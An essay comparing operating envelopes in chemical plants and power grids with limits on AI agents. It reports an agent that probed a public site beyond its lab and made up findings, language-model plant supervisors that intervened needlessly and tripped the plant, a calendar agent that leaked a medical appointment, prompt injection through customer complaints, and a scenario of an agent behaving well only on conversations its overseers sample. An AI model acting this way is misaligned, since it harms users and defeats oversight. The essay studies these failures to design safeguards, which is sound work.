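# Operating envelopes in industrial control as a template for bounding AI agents

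## How plants and grids keep automatic controllers within bounds

An operating envelope is the range of conditions and actions within which a system is allowed to run and its engineers have shown that it runs safely. Chemical plants, refineries and power grids have used such envelopes for decades. Automatic controllers adjust valves, pumps and generators around the clock within the envelope, without human approval for each move. Engineers add alarms, simpler fallback modes and shutdown equipment that works even when the controller is wrong. Some engineers now propose the same arrangement for AI agents, systems in which a language model pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. How much of this approach carries over depends on the assumptions that industrial engineers make about the process they control.

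### Feedback, and controllers stacked in layers

Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control as the active use of a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their desired values, or setpoints. In a tank where a reaction gives off heat, the input is the position of the cooling-water valve, which engineers call a manipulated variable because the controller sets it directly. The output is the temperature in the tank, a controlled variable, which the controller can influence only through the valve. A warm day that heats the cooling water is a disturbance.

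A feedback controller repeatedly measures a variable such as temperature, compares it with the setpoint and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference. A feedforward controller instead measures the disturbance and uses a model to correct for it in advance. Feedback is much less sensitive to errors in the model, as Skogestad points out, and only feedback can stabilise a process that would otherwise run away. The standard feedback device is the PID controller, which responds to the present error, the error accumulated over time and the rate at which the error is changing. The Taylor Instrument Company introduced the first general-purpose version in 1939, and PID loops still handle most of the control in process plants.

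A large plant has hundreds of such loops, and something has to choose their setpoints. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe the usual hierarchy:

| Runs about every | Layer | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Plant-wide optimisation | Steady targets for each unit of the plant |
| Hour | Unit optimisation | The most profitable steady operating point for one unit |
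| Minute | Model predictive control, or older logic that does the same job | Mainly the setpoints of the basic loops |
| Second | Basic PID loops | Valve positions |

Designers deliberately make each layer respond more slowly than the one beneath it, and Skogestad's rule of thumb is four to ten times more slowly. A simple loop covers about 98% of the distance to a new setpoint in four time constants (the standard measure of how quickly a loop responds), so the lower layer has effectively settled by the time the upper one moves again. At a ratio of three or less, the two layers start to interfere with each other and control gets worse.

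Few plants have every layer. According to Skogestad, industrial plants usually lack an optimisation layer, so people do that job by hand or engineers build a rough version of it into the control logic. Model predictive control is common in refineries and petrochemical plants but much rarer elsewhere.

That method, MPC for short, uses an explicit model to predict how the process will respond to future moves. At each interval, the controller calculates the best sequence of moves over a future period, with the limits on valves and temperatures included in the calculation. It applies only the first move, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation.

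An adaptive controller changes its own parameters or model from data while it runs. This helps when a process drifts, such as when a catalyst ages and last year's model no longer fits. But a stretch of unrepresentative data can leave the controller acting on a model that is worse than the old one.

Shutdown systems are separate from these controls. Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes normal operating limits, within which the control system works, from safe operating limits, which protective systems enforce. An alarm tells an operator that the plant has left its normal range. A trip acts automatically when a measurement reaches a set point tied to the safe limits, and takes the plant to a safe state, in which it can remain without causing harm. HSE wants the protective system to be sufficiently independent of the control system, so a safety instrumented system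 has its own sensors, logic and valves.

Power grids also have limits. A line that carries too much current overheats and sags, voltage has to stay within a band at every point in the network, and frequency holds steady only while generation matches consumption. Grid operators therefore keep enough spare capacity for the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component, a rule known as the N-1 criterion.

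### Why better control means running closer to the edge

Plants mostly buy better controllers so they can run closer to their limits. Qin and Badgwell note that the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several constraints meet, such as the highest temperature the equipment tolerates and the lowest purity the customer accepts. At that exact point, disturbances would push the process past a limit, so operators keep a margin, which costs money.

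*Process Control for the Process Industries Part 2* (2017), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives the example of a plant that defines hot water as 60 °C or above. The plant may choose a setpoint of 65 °C so that routine disturbances never take the temperature below 60. Heating the water those extra five degrees wastes energy. A controller that holds the temperature steadier allows a lower setpoint with the same reliability, an approach known in the industry as "narrow the variance, shift the target." Control engineers reduce the variance, but the people who run the plant decide whether to move the setpoint.

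Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, measured the effect of better automatic control on a column that distils ethanol from water. The product had to contain at least 74% ethanol by weight. When somebody adjusted a key ratio by hand, purity averaged 79.82% with a standard deviation of 2.495 points, and 4.2% of samples fell below the limit. With better automatic control, the standard deviation dropped to 0.263 points. The average then moved down to 74.54%, and 4.3% of samples fell below the limit.

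A short formula predicts the move. If the plant is to break the limit as often as before, its average can shift by

(1 − new standard deviation ÷ old standard deviation) × (limit − old average).

Here the formula gives a drop of 5.2 points, to about 74.6%, very close to the actual figure. Some of the agreement is luck, because the formula assumes that the old and new readings follow the same bell-shaped distribution, and the old ones had two humps. The whole improvement went into production rather than safety margin. The cushion shrank from 5.8 points to half a point, and the rate of violations did not change.

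In this case the limit was a product specification, and the worst outcome was weak ethanol. The same reasoning applies to equipment limits. Control Global's *Justify improved control via process economics* (2025) gives an illustration in which steadier pressure in a distillation column lets the operator raise the pressure setpoint towards the equipment's limit and push about 25% more vapour through. Typical gains are smaller. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reproduces one large vendor's figures, which put the extra throughput from advanced control at 3 to 5%. In a commodity business with thin profit margins, that is enough to create a constant incentive to run close to the limits. Running half a point from a limit also means relying on the estimate of the variance, and it leaves much less room than before for a kind of disturbance that is absent from the data.

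### A reactor with four temperatures

Suppose that a reactor normally runs at 80 °C. At 90 °C an alarm calls the operator, at 100 °C a trip shuts the reactor down, and 120 °C is the design temperature, the highest the vessel is designed to withstand. The order of these limits is standard. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a trade magazine for refiners, includes the rule that the shutdown function must act before the system reaches its design limit. The 20 degrees between the trip and the design temperature give the shutdown time to work.

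How much time there is to respond depends on the chemistry. By a rule of thumb in HSE's leaflet *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a reaction produces about twice as much heat for every 10 °C rise in temperature. Cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the cooling water. If the water is at 20 °C and cooling balances the reaction's heat at 80 °C, then at 100 °C the reaction produces four times as much heat, while the same flow of water removes only a third more. At 120 °C, the reaction produces sixteen times as much heat as at 80 °C, as long as the reactants last, while the water removes two thirds more.

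So the balance at 80 °C is unstable. Unless the controller opens the cooling valve further, a small rise in temperature causes a further rise, and once the valve is fully open the controller can't add more cooling. A reactor can be at 95 °C, below its trip temperature, and already too hot for cooling water alone to bring it back under control. Engineers call this thermal runaway. When a vessel breaks, the cause is usually the pressure that builds up as the contents heat, as HSE explains in its guidance on reaction hazards.

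Cooling system failure is the most common cause of runaway reactions, according to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a digest of lessons from chemical accidents. How far the temperature then rises depends on how much unreacted material is in the vessel, so operators can't judge the danger from the temperature alone. The rise can also trigger a second reaction, a decomposition, that releases more heat.

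The economics of the ethanol column also apply here. By the same rule of thumb, a reactor makes product about 40% faster at 85 °C than at 80 °C. A plant manager with a good new controller will want to run at 85 °C, which halves the distance to the alarm.

### An agent that runs a shop

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an AI agent as a decision-maker that observes, acts, and observes the result in a loop. On paper, this loop looks much like the one around the reactor. One example is an agent that runs an online shop. It answers customers, and it can issue refunds, order stock and change the customer database. Each of these is a tool call, a single action on the outside world, and corresponds to a valve movement. The shop's cash balance and stock levels correspond to the temperature.

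The parallel between valve positions and tool calls is limited. A valve position is a single number between closed and open, with a physical stop at each end. A tool call combines a choice of tool with whatever the agent writes into it, and a small error in a database command can change every customer's address instead of one. An operator can close a valve a second after opening it, though the heat already released stays in the tank. The shop can cancel a stock order until the supplier ships it, and it can restore a database if somebody kept a backup, but it probably can't recover a refund sent to a stranger.

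The surroundings differ even more, because customers adapt to how the agent responds, while cooling water does not adapt to the controller. If a certain kind of complaint reliably produces a refund, the shop will receive more complaints of that kind. Some may contain text written to steer the language model, an attack known as prompt injection. Results are also harder to measure, since a thermometer can measure the reactor's temperature but no instrument can measure whether a customer was treated fairly, and the agent's own account of what it did may be false.

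Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, met two of these problems in a home experiment. The agent's job was to map the weak points of a deliberately insecure practice web shop that Buchanan had installed on an isolated machine. Its instructions did not distinguish this shop from a public copy on the internet, and the agent probed the public copy. It also made up plausible findings when some steps failed. Buchanan fixed the first problem by restricting the agent to the lab's network addresses, and the second by requiring the raw output of every tool next to each conclusion. This is one hobby project, with no count of how often anything went wrong, but both fixes changed the agent's surroundings and left the model as it was. Buchanan likens them to an aircraft's flight envelope, the limits of speed, load and altitude within which it can fly freely.

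### The case for borrowing, and the doubt

Buchanan's repairs illustrate the argument for borrowing from industrial control, which is that nobody needs to trust an optimiser whose surroundings bound it. Refinery engineers fix what an MPC may move and how far, and build the trips separately, so they don't have to rely on its judgement. Nowaczyk makes the equivalent claim for agents, that reliability is "first and foremost, an architectural property". The chapter works through an imaginary agent that looks after a fleet of vehicles. It can read sensor data freely, but it can act only by reducing a vehicle's power, reversibly and within a cap. If any check fails, it does nothing and calls a person. The design is well thought out, but no measurements support it.

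Operating envelopes may not transfer well to a shop, because its owner does not understand the business the way plant engineers understand their processes. Model predictive control needs an explicit model of the process, and engineers find the limits by testing. For example, the Health and Safety Executive describes instruments that heat a few milligrams of a mixture to find the temperature at which it decomposes. A shop could try out a refund policy on a few hundred customers, but customers adapt, and next month's customers may behave differently.

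Controllers can often work without a detailed physical model of the plant. Qin and Badgwell explain that process units differ too much for models built from basic physics to be economical, so engineers usually make small changes to the plant's inputs and fit a model to its response. Skogestad goes further and argues that simple control elements can run complex processes with only limited information. Even the simplest loop, however, needs a variable worth measuring and an action known to push it in the right direction. These are fairly easy to find for the shop's cash balance, but may be hard to find for the integrity of its customer records.

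In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) had language models supervise a simulated chemical plant. The models worked above the basic control loops and could not operate valves directly. They could change nine setpoints within bounds, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, start one of four audited procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown. Software checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for setpoint changes and new loops, simulated the next six hours.

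Without supervision, the basic loops tripped the plant in 15 of 39 runs (13 scenarios, each repeated with three different patterns of measurement noise). With models supervising the loops, 3 of 156 runs across four configurations ended in a trip. That is a good result for bounded autonomy, but the models contributed less to it than they appear to. In the same 39 runs, a nine-rule script had no trips, and a conventional advanced control scheme had none and made more product. Removing the checks from the main configuration changed none of its 39 outcomes, which suggests that the short menu of prepared actions and the basic loops provided most of the protection.

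In 60 runs the right course was to leave the plant alone, but the models intervened in 40 of them. One intervention drained a vessel until the plant tripped. Each of its five moves had passed the checks, because the harm built up over more hours than the simulation covered. This happened even though Alhazmi gave the simulation the exact state of the plant and advance knowledge of the disturbance. A real plant has to estimate its state from noisy instruments, and a shop has no simulator of its customers.

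## Deciding the limits: from hazards to numbers

Deciding the operating limits for a reactor in a chemical plant usually involves a hazard study, in which engineers and operators go through the equipment on paper and imagine how each part could depart from its intended behaviour. A widely used form is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for which the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes a guide, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

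The team follows a fixed routine, set out in teaching material from the University of Idaho. It picks a component and notes its design intention, for example that cooling water flows around the reactor at a certain rate. It picks a parameter, such as flow, and combines it with a guide word, such as "less". The team then lists what could cause less flow (a blocked filter, a failing pump) and what would follow (a rising temperature). It judges whether the existing protection is adequate, suggests a change if not, and moves on to the next guide word. After the last guide word, it takes the next parameter. The guide words also apply to procedures. In the US Department of Energy's handbook, DOE (2004), "none" means that somebody leaves out a step, and "more" means that a step runs too long.

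In the United States, federal rule 29 CFR 1910.119 requires a hazard study for processes that hold more than a threshold quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, lists HAZOP as one of several acceptable methods. Before the study, the employer must write down safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure, flow, composition and the like, and evaluate the consequences of going outside them. The study team must include someone who has worked with the process, and a team must update the study at least every five years. Operators then get written procedures that state the operating limits, the consequences of a deviation and the steps to correct or avoid it.

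Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* warns that the popular phrase "safe operating limits" can cause confusion, because an operating limit may have nothing to do with safety. A plant might keep its reactor above 75 °C only because lower temperatures make a poor product.

### Limits for slow damage

Overheating can wreck a reactor in minutes, but corrosion may take years, and it can thin a pipe while the temperature and pressure look normal. Refineries therefore set integrity operating windows, which are limits on the variables that govern this slower damage. The usual guide is the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice RP 584, *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), which sorts the limits into critical, standard and informational by how quickly damage follows. *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (Caserta,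 2020) gives typical times of hours to days for a critical limit and weeks to months for a standard one. Informational limits cover variables that matter only in the long term.

*Prevent Corrosion and Ensure Reliability* (AIChE, 2020), by the metallurgical engineer Danis, gives examples of refinery limits. Acidic water at the top of a crude oil distillation column corrodes metal rapidly, so its acidity has a critical limit and often an alarm. Extra sulphur in the crude increases corrosion above 260 °C, but the damage is slow enough for the refinery to plan a response, so sulphur has a standard limit. Nitrogen in the feed can eventually lead to salts that pit the metal. The refinery can't readily control the nitrogen, so engineers record its trend.

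Staying inside the window makes the corrosion rate predictable, but as Caserta points out, the rate can still be high. An inspection plan assumes certain operating conditions for years ahead, and the windows keep those assumptions true. Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, describes what happens as a variable drifts. At first the equipment may age faster than planned, and specialists watch it closely. At the safe operating limit, operators must bring the plant back immediately, and engineers should assess whether the equipment is still fit for service.

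### How far below the limit to act

A response takes time, so it has to start before the variable reaches the limit. The simplest calculation of the margin is

margin = rate of approach × response time.

If a reactor heats at 2 °C a minute, and detection plus cooling take 5 minutes, the temperature rises 10 °C before the response takes effect, so action must start 10 °C below the limit.

This holds only if 2 °C a minute is the fastest the reactor will heat on the way up. Suppose the reactor that trips at 100 °C and has a design temperature of 120 °C has lost its normal cooling. Heat production, and so the rate of heating, doubles with every 10 °C. If the reactor is heating at 2 °C a minute at 100 °C, it reaches about 117 °C after five minutes, where the simple formula gives 110 °C. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, the trip acts at a true temperature of 102 °C and the reactor reaches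 about 125 °C, past its design temperature. A response that took more than about seven minutes from 100 °C would come too late for any vessel, unless the reactants ran out first. The engineers would have to start the response at a lower temperature, where the reaction is slower, or find a faster way to cool the reactor.

Some processes leave almost no time to respond. For automated experiments at large X-ray and neutron facilities, Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, proposes that the whole loop from measurement to action should take no more than a tenth of the time in which the process changes noticeably. If a crack grows at one micrometre a second and researchers want to track it to a tenth of a micrometre, the process changes noticeably in 100 milliseconds, so the loop should take no more than 10 milliseconds. Sending one 100-megabyte image over a standard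 10-gigabit connection takes about 80 milliseconds. No choice of limit can remove that delay, and Le Houx would have the system hand control back to a person.

### The same procedure for a shop agent

A HAZOP team could treat each of the shop agent's four tools as a component. For refunds, with the reactor's cooling water alongside for comparison, the guide words might give:

| Guide word | Cooling water to the reactor | Refunds by the shop agent |
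|---|---|---|
| None | The pump stops and the reactor overheats | A customer with a valid claim gets nothing |
| More | The reaction slows and unreacted material builds up | The agent pays the same refund twice |
| Less | The temperature creeps up | The refund covers only part of the price |
| Reverse | Chemicals flow back into the water supply | The agent charges the customer again |
| As well as | Dirt in the water fouls the cooling surface | The agent also changes the customer's address |
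| Part of | The water lacks antifreeze and freezes in winter | The agent records the refund but sends no money |
| Other than | Another liquid gets into the pipe | The money goes to a stranger |

This list is useful and takes an afternoon to make. The last row covers many more possibilities for the refund tool than for the cooling-water pipe. Only a few liquids can get into the pipe, because somebody has to have connected them. "Other than the right refund" covers every other payment the tool accepts, and for the tool that answers customers, the same row would cover anything the agent can write.

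To turn the list of hazards into limits, the owner has to decide what to limit. The owner could limit outcomes, for example by allowing no more than $5,000 in losses a day and no deletions of customer records. The database log gives an exact count of deletions, but losses are harder to measure. The bank account shows how much money was paid out but not how much was paid out wrongly, and the shop may not learn which refunds were fraudulent until weeks later.

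Limits on actions are the easiest to check. Before issuing a refund, software can confirm that it is no larger than $100 and that fewer than twenty have been issued that hour. These checks are more exact than a thermometer reading, but they measure harm only indirectly, since twenty refunds of $100 may all be justified or all be wrong.

Limits on wording are the hardest to set, because a program can't recognise a promise by its pattern as it can a credit card number. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent whose user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues to explain why. A second language model could screen outgoing emails, but it would miss this one if it failed to infer from the appointment's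 title that the matter was private, and it might also block harmless messages. It can score each email, but the score depends on its reading of the text, which may be wrong in the same way as the first model's.

The margin calculation does carry over, at least for money. An agent that issues twenty $100 refunds an hour pays out $2,000 an hour. If the shop's owner takes two hours to notice a problem and switch the agent off, it can pay out another $4,000. To keep the day's refunds within $5,000, the alarm has to sound at $1,000, which may be a normal morning's total. With a cap of five refunds an hour, the agent can pay out only $1,000 in those two hours, so the alarm can wait until $4,000. The owner can choose this maximum rate, whereas the reactor's chemistry determines how fast it heats. If a second agent used the same account, the two would have to share the cap.

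The $5,000 is also the owner's choice, though, based on what the business can afford, whereas a design temperature of 120 °C depends on the vessel. The shop could at least collect data on what is normal, as refineries do. Danis reports in the AIChE article that some refiners want at least 12 measurements before they accept a baseline. Twelve days of refunds would show the owner what a typical day looks like, but not how far refunds can depart from it before they cause trouble.

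### The conditions under which a limit holds

A margin calculated for cooling water at 20 °C may be too small in a heatwave. Makers of automated vehicles write such assumptions down as an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend the system to work. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) defines one for robots that carry goods in Amazon's warehouses. The domain includes a structured indoor floor, light between 1,000 and 10,000 lux, speeds up to 2 metres a second and at most 40 robots in a zone.

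The number of robots matters because it affects the response time. In one of Negri's scenarios, a system designed for 20 robots has to handle 50, and its delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, a robot travels 4 centimetres before it begins to brake with the shorter delay, and 36 centimetres with the longer one.

An operational design domain is different from a safe set, the states from which some available sequence of actions still keeps the system within its limits. A robot that travels at 2 metres a second half a metre from a person may satisfy every condition in Negri's domain and still be unable to stop in time. *Safe-SDL*, a 2026 framework for automated laboratories, puts the difference in mathematical form. *Safe-SDL* (2026) writes the domain as a list of conditions

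cᵢ(x) ≤ 0,

where x is the state of the laboratory and each cᵢ stands for one requirement, such as a maximum temperature. If the maximum is 100 °C, the condition is T − 100 ≤ 0. Separately, it defines a safety envelope, the region from which the system is certain to be able to stay within those conditions. A thermometer is enough to check the temperature condition, whereas finding the envelope also takes a model of where the temperature will go next, a calculation that belongs with the checking of individual actions.

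The same gap exists in the shop example. Suppose the owner sets a limit that the bank balance must stay above zero. If the shop has $10,000 in the bank and $12,000 of stock on order that nobody can cancel, it is within the limit today. But unless enough sales come in before the invoices do, nothing the agent does tomorrow will keep it there.

Part of the shop agent's domain is easy to write. It could cover orders less than 60 days old, customers in one country and hours when the payment system is working, all of which software can check. But the calculation behind a refund limit probably also relies on most customers being honest, which the shop has no instrument to measure.

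### Limits on the order and timing of commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses people want to prevent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, from deaths to the leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For example, engineers can't control the wind that carries a toxic gas towards a town, so the hazard is the release of the gas. Inverting that hazard gives the constraint that the plant must not release the gas.

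The analysts then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. They consider four ways each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give the command when it is needed, give it when it would cause harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for possible causes of each, such as a controller treating a shut valve as open.

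Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* analyzes a reactor in which a computer controls one valve for a toxic catalyst and another for cooling water. The resulting constraints include two on the order and timing of commands: the computer must not open the catalyst valve while the water valve is shut, and it must open the water valve within X seconds of opening the catalyst valve. Rules like these suit an AI agent's tool calls well because software can check the order of two calls without interpreting either one. For example, a shop agent might have to check a customer's identity before it pays a refund, or make a backup before it deletes a record.

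Thomas does not give X a value, and the handbook's aircraft example likewise requires braking within "TBD seconds" of landing. STPA identifies the kind of limit the system needs, but the number has to come from a calculation or a test. If the reactor is 20 °C below its temperature limit and heats at no more than 2 °C a minute without water, X can be at most ten minutes, minus the time the valve and the water need to take effect.

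Negri proposes such numbers for the warehouse robots. A robot may travel at no more than 1 metre a second within 2 metres of a person, and half that within 1 metre. When it detects somebody within its braking distance, it must issue the stop command within 100 milliseconds in at least 95% of cases. These are design targets, and trials in working warehouses had not begun when Negri presented them in March 2026.

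Thomas lists several comparisons in which STPA found more than older methods. For instance, an existing study of a blood gas analyser had found 75 causes of accidents, and a student using STPA found 175. In a blind study of a nuclear plant's cooling systems, only STPA found the scenario behind a real accident. But Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and every comparison on the list favours STPA. Finding more causes also doesn't show that the system became safer.

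### Loss of control as a control problem

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to the fear that people will become unable to direct or stop advanced AI systems. In STPA's theory of accidents, a system becomes unsafe when it leaves the bounds that a controller was supposed to enforce, so every such accident is a loss of control. The paper treats the AI as part of the process that a human controller oversees. The human can change the AI's instructions, add safeguards or shut it down, and uses some form of monitoring to learn what the AI is doing.

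They then list how each part of this loop can fail. The human may set the wrong limits, respond too slowly, or depend on the AI too much to turn it off. The human may also misjudge what the AI can do or what it is trying to achieve. The AI may ignore a command, and it may send false information back through the monitoring. This last possibility has no real counterpart in the reactor, where a thermometer can fail but the chemicals behave the same whether or not anyone is reading it.

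The worked example is an imaginary agent that reads the chats of terrorism suspects for an intelligence agency and flags bomb plots. Its overseers check a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations. In one scenario, the agent predicts which conversations the overseers will check and behaves properly only on those. The overseers see no misbehavior in their sample, so they don't intervene.

This is useful as a list of things to worry about, but it doesn't set limits. In the general table of failures, the entry under "hazard" is "System safety constraint X not met", and users must supply X for their own system. The chat example names a hazard, an unidentified bombing threat, but the overseers can't count such threats because they learn of one only if it turns up in a sample or another source reports it. The example doesn't give a tolerable rate of missed threats or a sample size that would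 detect that rate.

Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework leaves a good deal out. The table lists misaligned goals as a cause of failure, but the framework does not address how to give an AI the right goals, or whether anyone should build or deploy it. The detailed analysis covers only the period of operation and excludes interactions among several AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and controllers that are themselves AIs or people working with AI help. Some of these arrangements are already familiar. Doshi and colleagues, for example, describe agents that call on other agents, and guard models that screen an agent's tool calls. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no effective control loop is possible for such a system, the analysis might at least reveal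 that before somebody builds it.

### Harms that nobody listed

A plant can manage with a short list of limits because its hazards show up as changes in a few physical quantities. A blocked filter, a failed pump and a mistaken command can all make the temperature rise, and the trip at 100 °C acts whatever the cause. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) applies this to AI in hazardous plants. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that the process reacts to its own physical state, whoever disturbed it. Giving control to an AI therefore does not change the safe limits, but it creates new ways to reach them, including a series of small changes that each look reasonable.

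The shop has little existing work to draw on. A leaked address, an unauthorised promise and a corrupted order history have no measurement in common. Money comes closest, but a lawsuit or a lost customer may take months to show up in the accounts. Refinery engineers also know a lot about how their equipment decays. They know that sulphur attacks hot steel, for example, so they can monitor sulphur levels long before a pipe leaks. There is no comparable body of knowledge about how an agent gradually damages a business.

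Hazard studies in plants miss things too, and Barrett and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list. But a cause that the plant's team missed will often still change a temperature or pressure that somebody is measuring, while a harm that the shop's owner never thought of may not show up on the dashboard at all.

More systematic listing helps only up to a point. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model carries out STPA. Ordinary software creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. For one shop agent with four tools, that makes 16 slots. But the model also proposes the losses, hazards and control structure from which the software builds the slots, so if it omits a controller or command, the software creates no slot for it.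 A single slot for harmful replies also has to cover every harmful thing the agent could write.

The problem is worse when users can ask for anything. *ARGOS* (2026), a proposal for analysing robots that follow spoken or written instructions, criticises existing methods for starting from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift". Lifting may be harmless in tests but dangerous when somebody asks the robot to carry a pan of hot oil past a child. The hazard comes from the instruction, which the engineers don't have when they write the list.

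One way to make an agent's limits easier to set is to give it a narrower job. Doshi and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precise safety requirements for them, so they chose an agent that only resolves calendar conflicts. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. With so few tools, they could adapt STPA to derive safety requirements and turn these into rules that software can enforce. One rule forbids emails that reveal an event's details to anyone who isn't attending, unless the user agrees. Another requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after it changes an event.

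They tested the rules on a formal model of the agent, using a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a certain length. Without the rules, the program quickly found private information leaking into emails. With them, it found no violations, and the agent could still move a meeting and tell the participants. This is stronger evidence than trial runs, but it applies to a model of the agent and depends on each tool correctly labelling its data as private or public. Software to enforce the rules on a real agent was still a plan when the paper appeared.

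Doshi and colleagues accept that such guarantees make the agent somewhat less useful. Their most conservative policy forbids the agent to send any email after it has read the calendar. Taken literally, this would also block the messages it has to send to attendees, since it must read the calendar to find a clash. A milder option is to let it send approved templates without asking. But clashes often have no single solution, and the agent was meant to resolve them by negotiating with people by email, which templates would limit. Asking the user to confirm doubtful messages still lets the agent negotiate, provided the requests are rare enough that the user keeps reading them.

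The agent is useful here because it can write free text, but that is also how it disclosed the medical appointment, through one of only three tools. If the owner replaces free text with templates, a team can work through the list of possible harms, but the agent does little more than an ordinary scheduling program.

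## Leaving room for failure and sharing capacity in power grids

The limits on a reactor or a refund tool apply to one piece of equipment or one agent at a time. In a power grid, when one line fails, its load shifts to others almost instantly, so a line can be well within its own limit and still be one failure away from an overload. Grid operators therefore set limits that leave room for the next failure.

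The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) describes the physical limits of a power grid. Thermal limits keep a line from overheating and sagging too far. A line typically has a normal rating and a higher emergency rating for short periods. If the voltage falls below its allowed range, motors suffer damage and the system may collapse. If it rises above that range, electricity can arc between a conductor and nearby objects. Stability limits cap the power sent over lines so that, after a sudden fault, the voltage recovers and all the generators keep turning in step.

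Power divides among all available paths according to their impedance, roughly how strongly each path opposes alternating current, so operators usually can't steer it down a chosen line. To relieve an overloaded line, they mainly change how much each generator produces.

### Capacity that stays unused

Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, bring power to a town. Together they could carry 200 MW, but if one failed, the other would have to carry the whole load. Under the N-1 criterion, the pair may therefore carry only 100 MW.

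The limit is higher if the operators can respond quickly. If each line can bear 120 MW for 15 minutes, and generators in the town can replace 20 MW within that time, the pair may carry 120 MW. For n identical lines with normal rating R and short-term rating E, the limit is the smaller of

n × R and (n − 1) × E.

With ten such lines, the limit is the full 1,000 MW if operators can shift 100 MW within 15 minutes of a failure. Less capacity has to be left unused when many components share the load and someone can act quickly.

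After a failure, the old limit no longer applies. The town now depends on a single line, and the operators have to prepare for losing that one too, for instance by starting more local generators. Under the North American rules in force in 2003, operators had at most 30 minutes to prepare the grid for the next failure.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, uses the term "system operating limit". OpenEI's *Definition* defines this as the value that satisfies the most restrictive of the criteria for equipment ratings, voltage and stability, both before and after a failure, for a given network configuration. People have interpreted the term in so many ways that a NERC drafting team wrote *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification* to explain it.

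The most serious of these are interconnection reliability operating limits. Violating one could lead to instability or a cascade of outages. Each limit has a maximum time for which the grid may exceed it, which can never be longer than 30 minutes, according to PS-Wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*.

### August 2003: outside the limits without knowing it

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, on the network of a utility called FirstEnergy. Just before 15:05 that afternoon, by the Task Force's reconstruction, the network could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then three major lines failed within 36 minutes:

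| Time | Line | Load when it failed, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

All three lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. N-1 protects well if failures are rare and independent, because a second failure is then unlikely before operators have dealt with the first. These lines ran along different routes but depended on the same tree-trimming programme. Each failure also pushed more power onto the remaining lines. When Hanna–Juniper failed, the load on Star–South Canton rose from 82% to 120% of the line's normal rating.

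After the first failure, every line was still within its normal rating. But losing the Hanna–Juniper line would now push another line past its emergency rating, so the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion. Detecting this requires a contingency analysis, which simulates each possible failure in turn, because a display of current line loads doesn't show it. FirstEnergy did not routinely run one. The regional coordinator, MISO, had a program for this, but it was out of action for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had turned off its automatic trigger to fix a fault and forgotten to turn it back on.

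FirstEnergy's operators didn't know that they had lost the first line. Their alarm software had stalled at about 14:14, and they had no alarm to warn them that it had failed. When the server running it failed at 14:41, a backup took over automatically, but the stalled program was transferred to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. A neighbouring utility had phoned at 14:32 about a brief trip on the Star–South Canton line, but the operators had seen no alarm and did not pursue it. They began to recognise the problem at about 15:45.

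Better information might not have prevented the blackout. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, so operators who took the full 30 minutes to make the grid secure again would have been too late. By 15:46, the only remedy left was cutting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that might not have worked. Smaller lines failed under the extra load, and the loss of another major line at 16:06 started a cascade that blacked out much of the region within minutes.

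FirstEnergy's ratings for many lines also assumed a cooling wind of 1.9 metres a second, but parts of the Akron area had 0.6 or less that afternoon. The investigators blamed the trees rather than overheating, but in such light wind a line at its rated load would run hotter than its engineers had calculated.

### April 2025: generators that did not do what the calculation assumed

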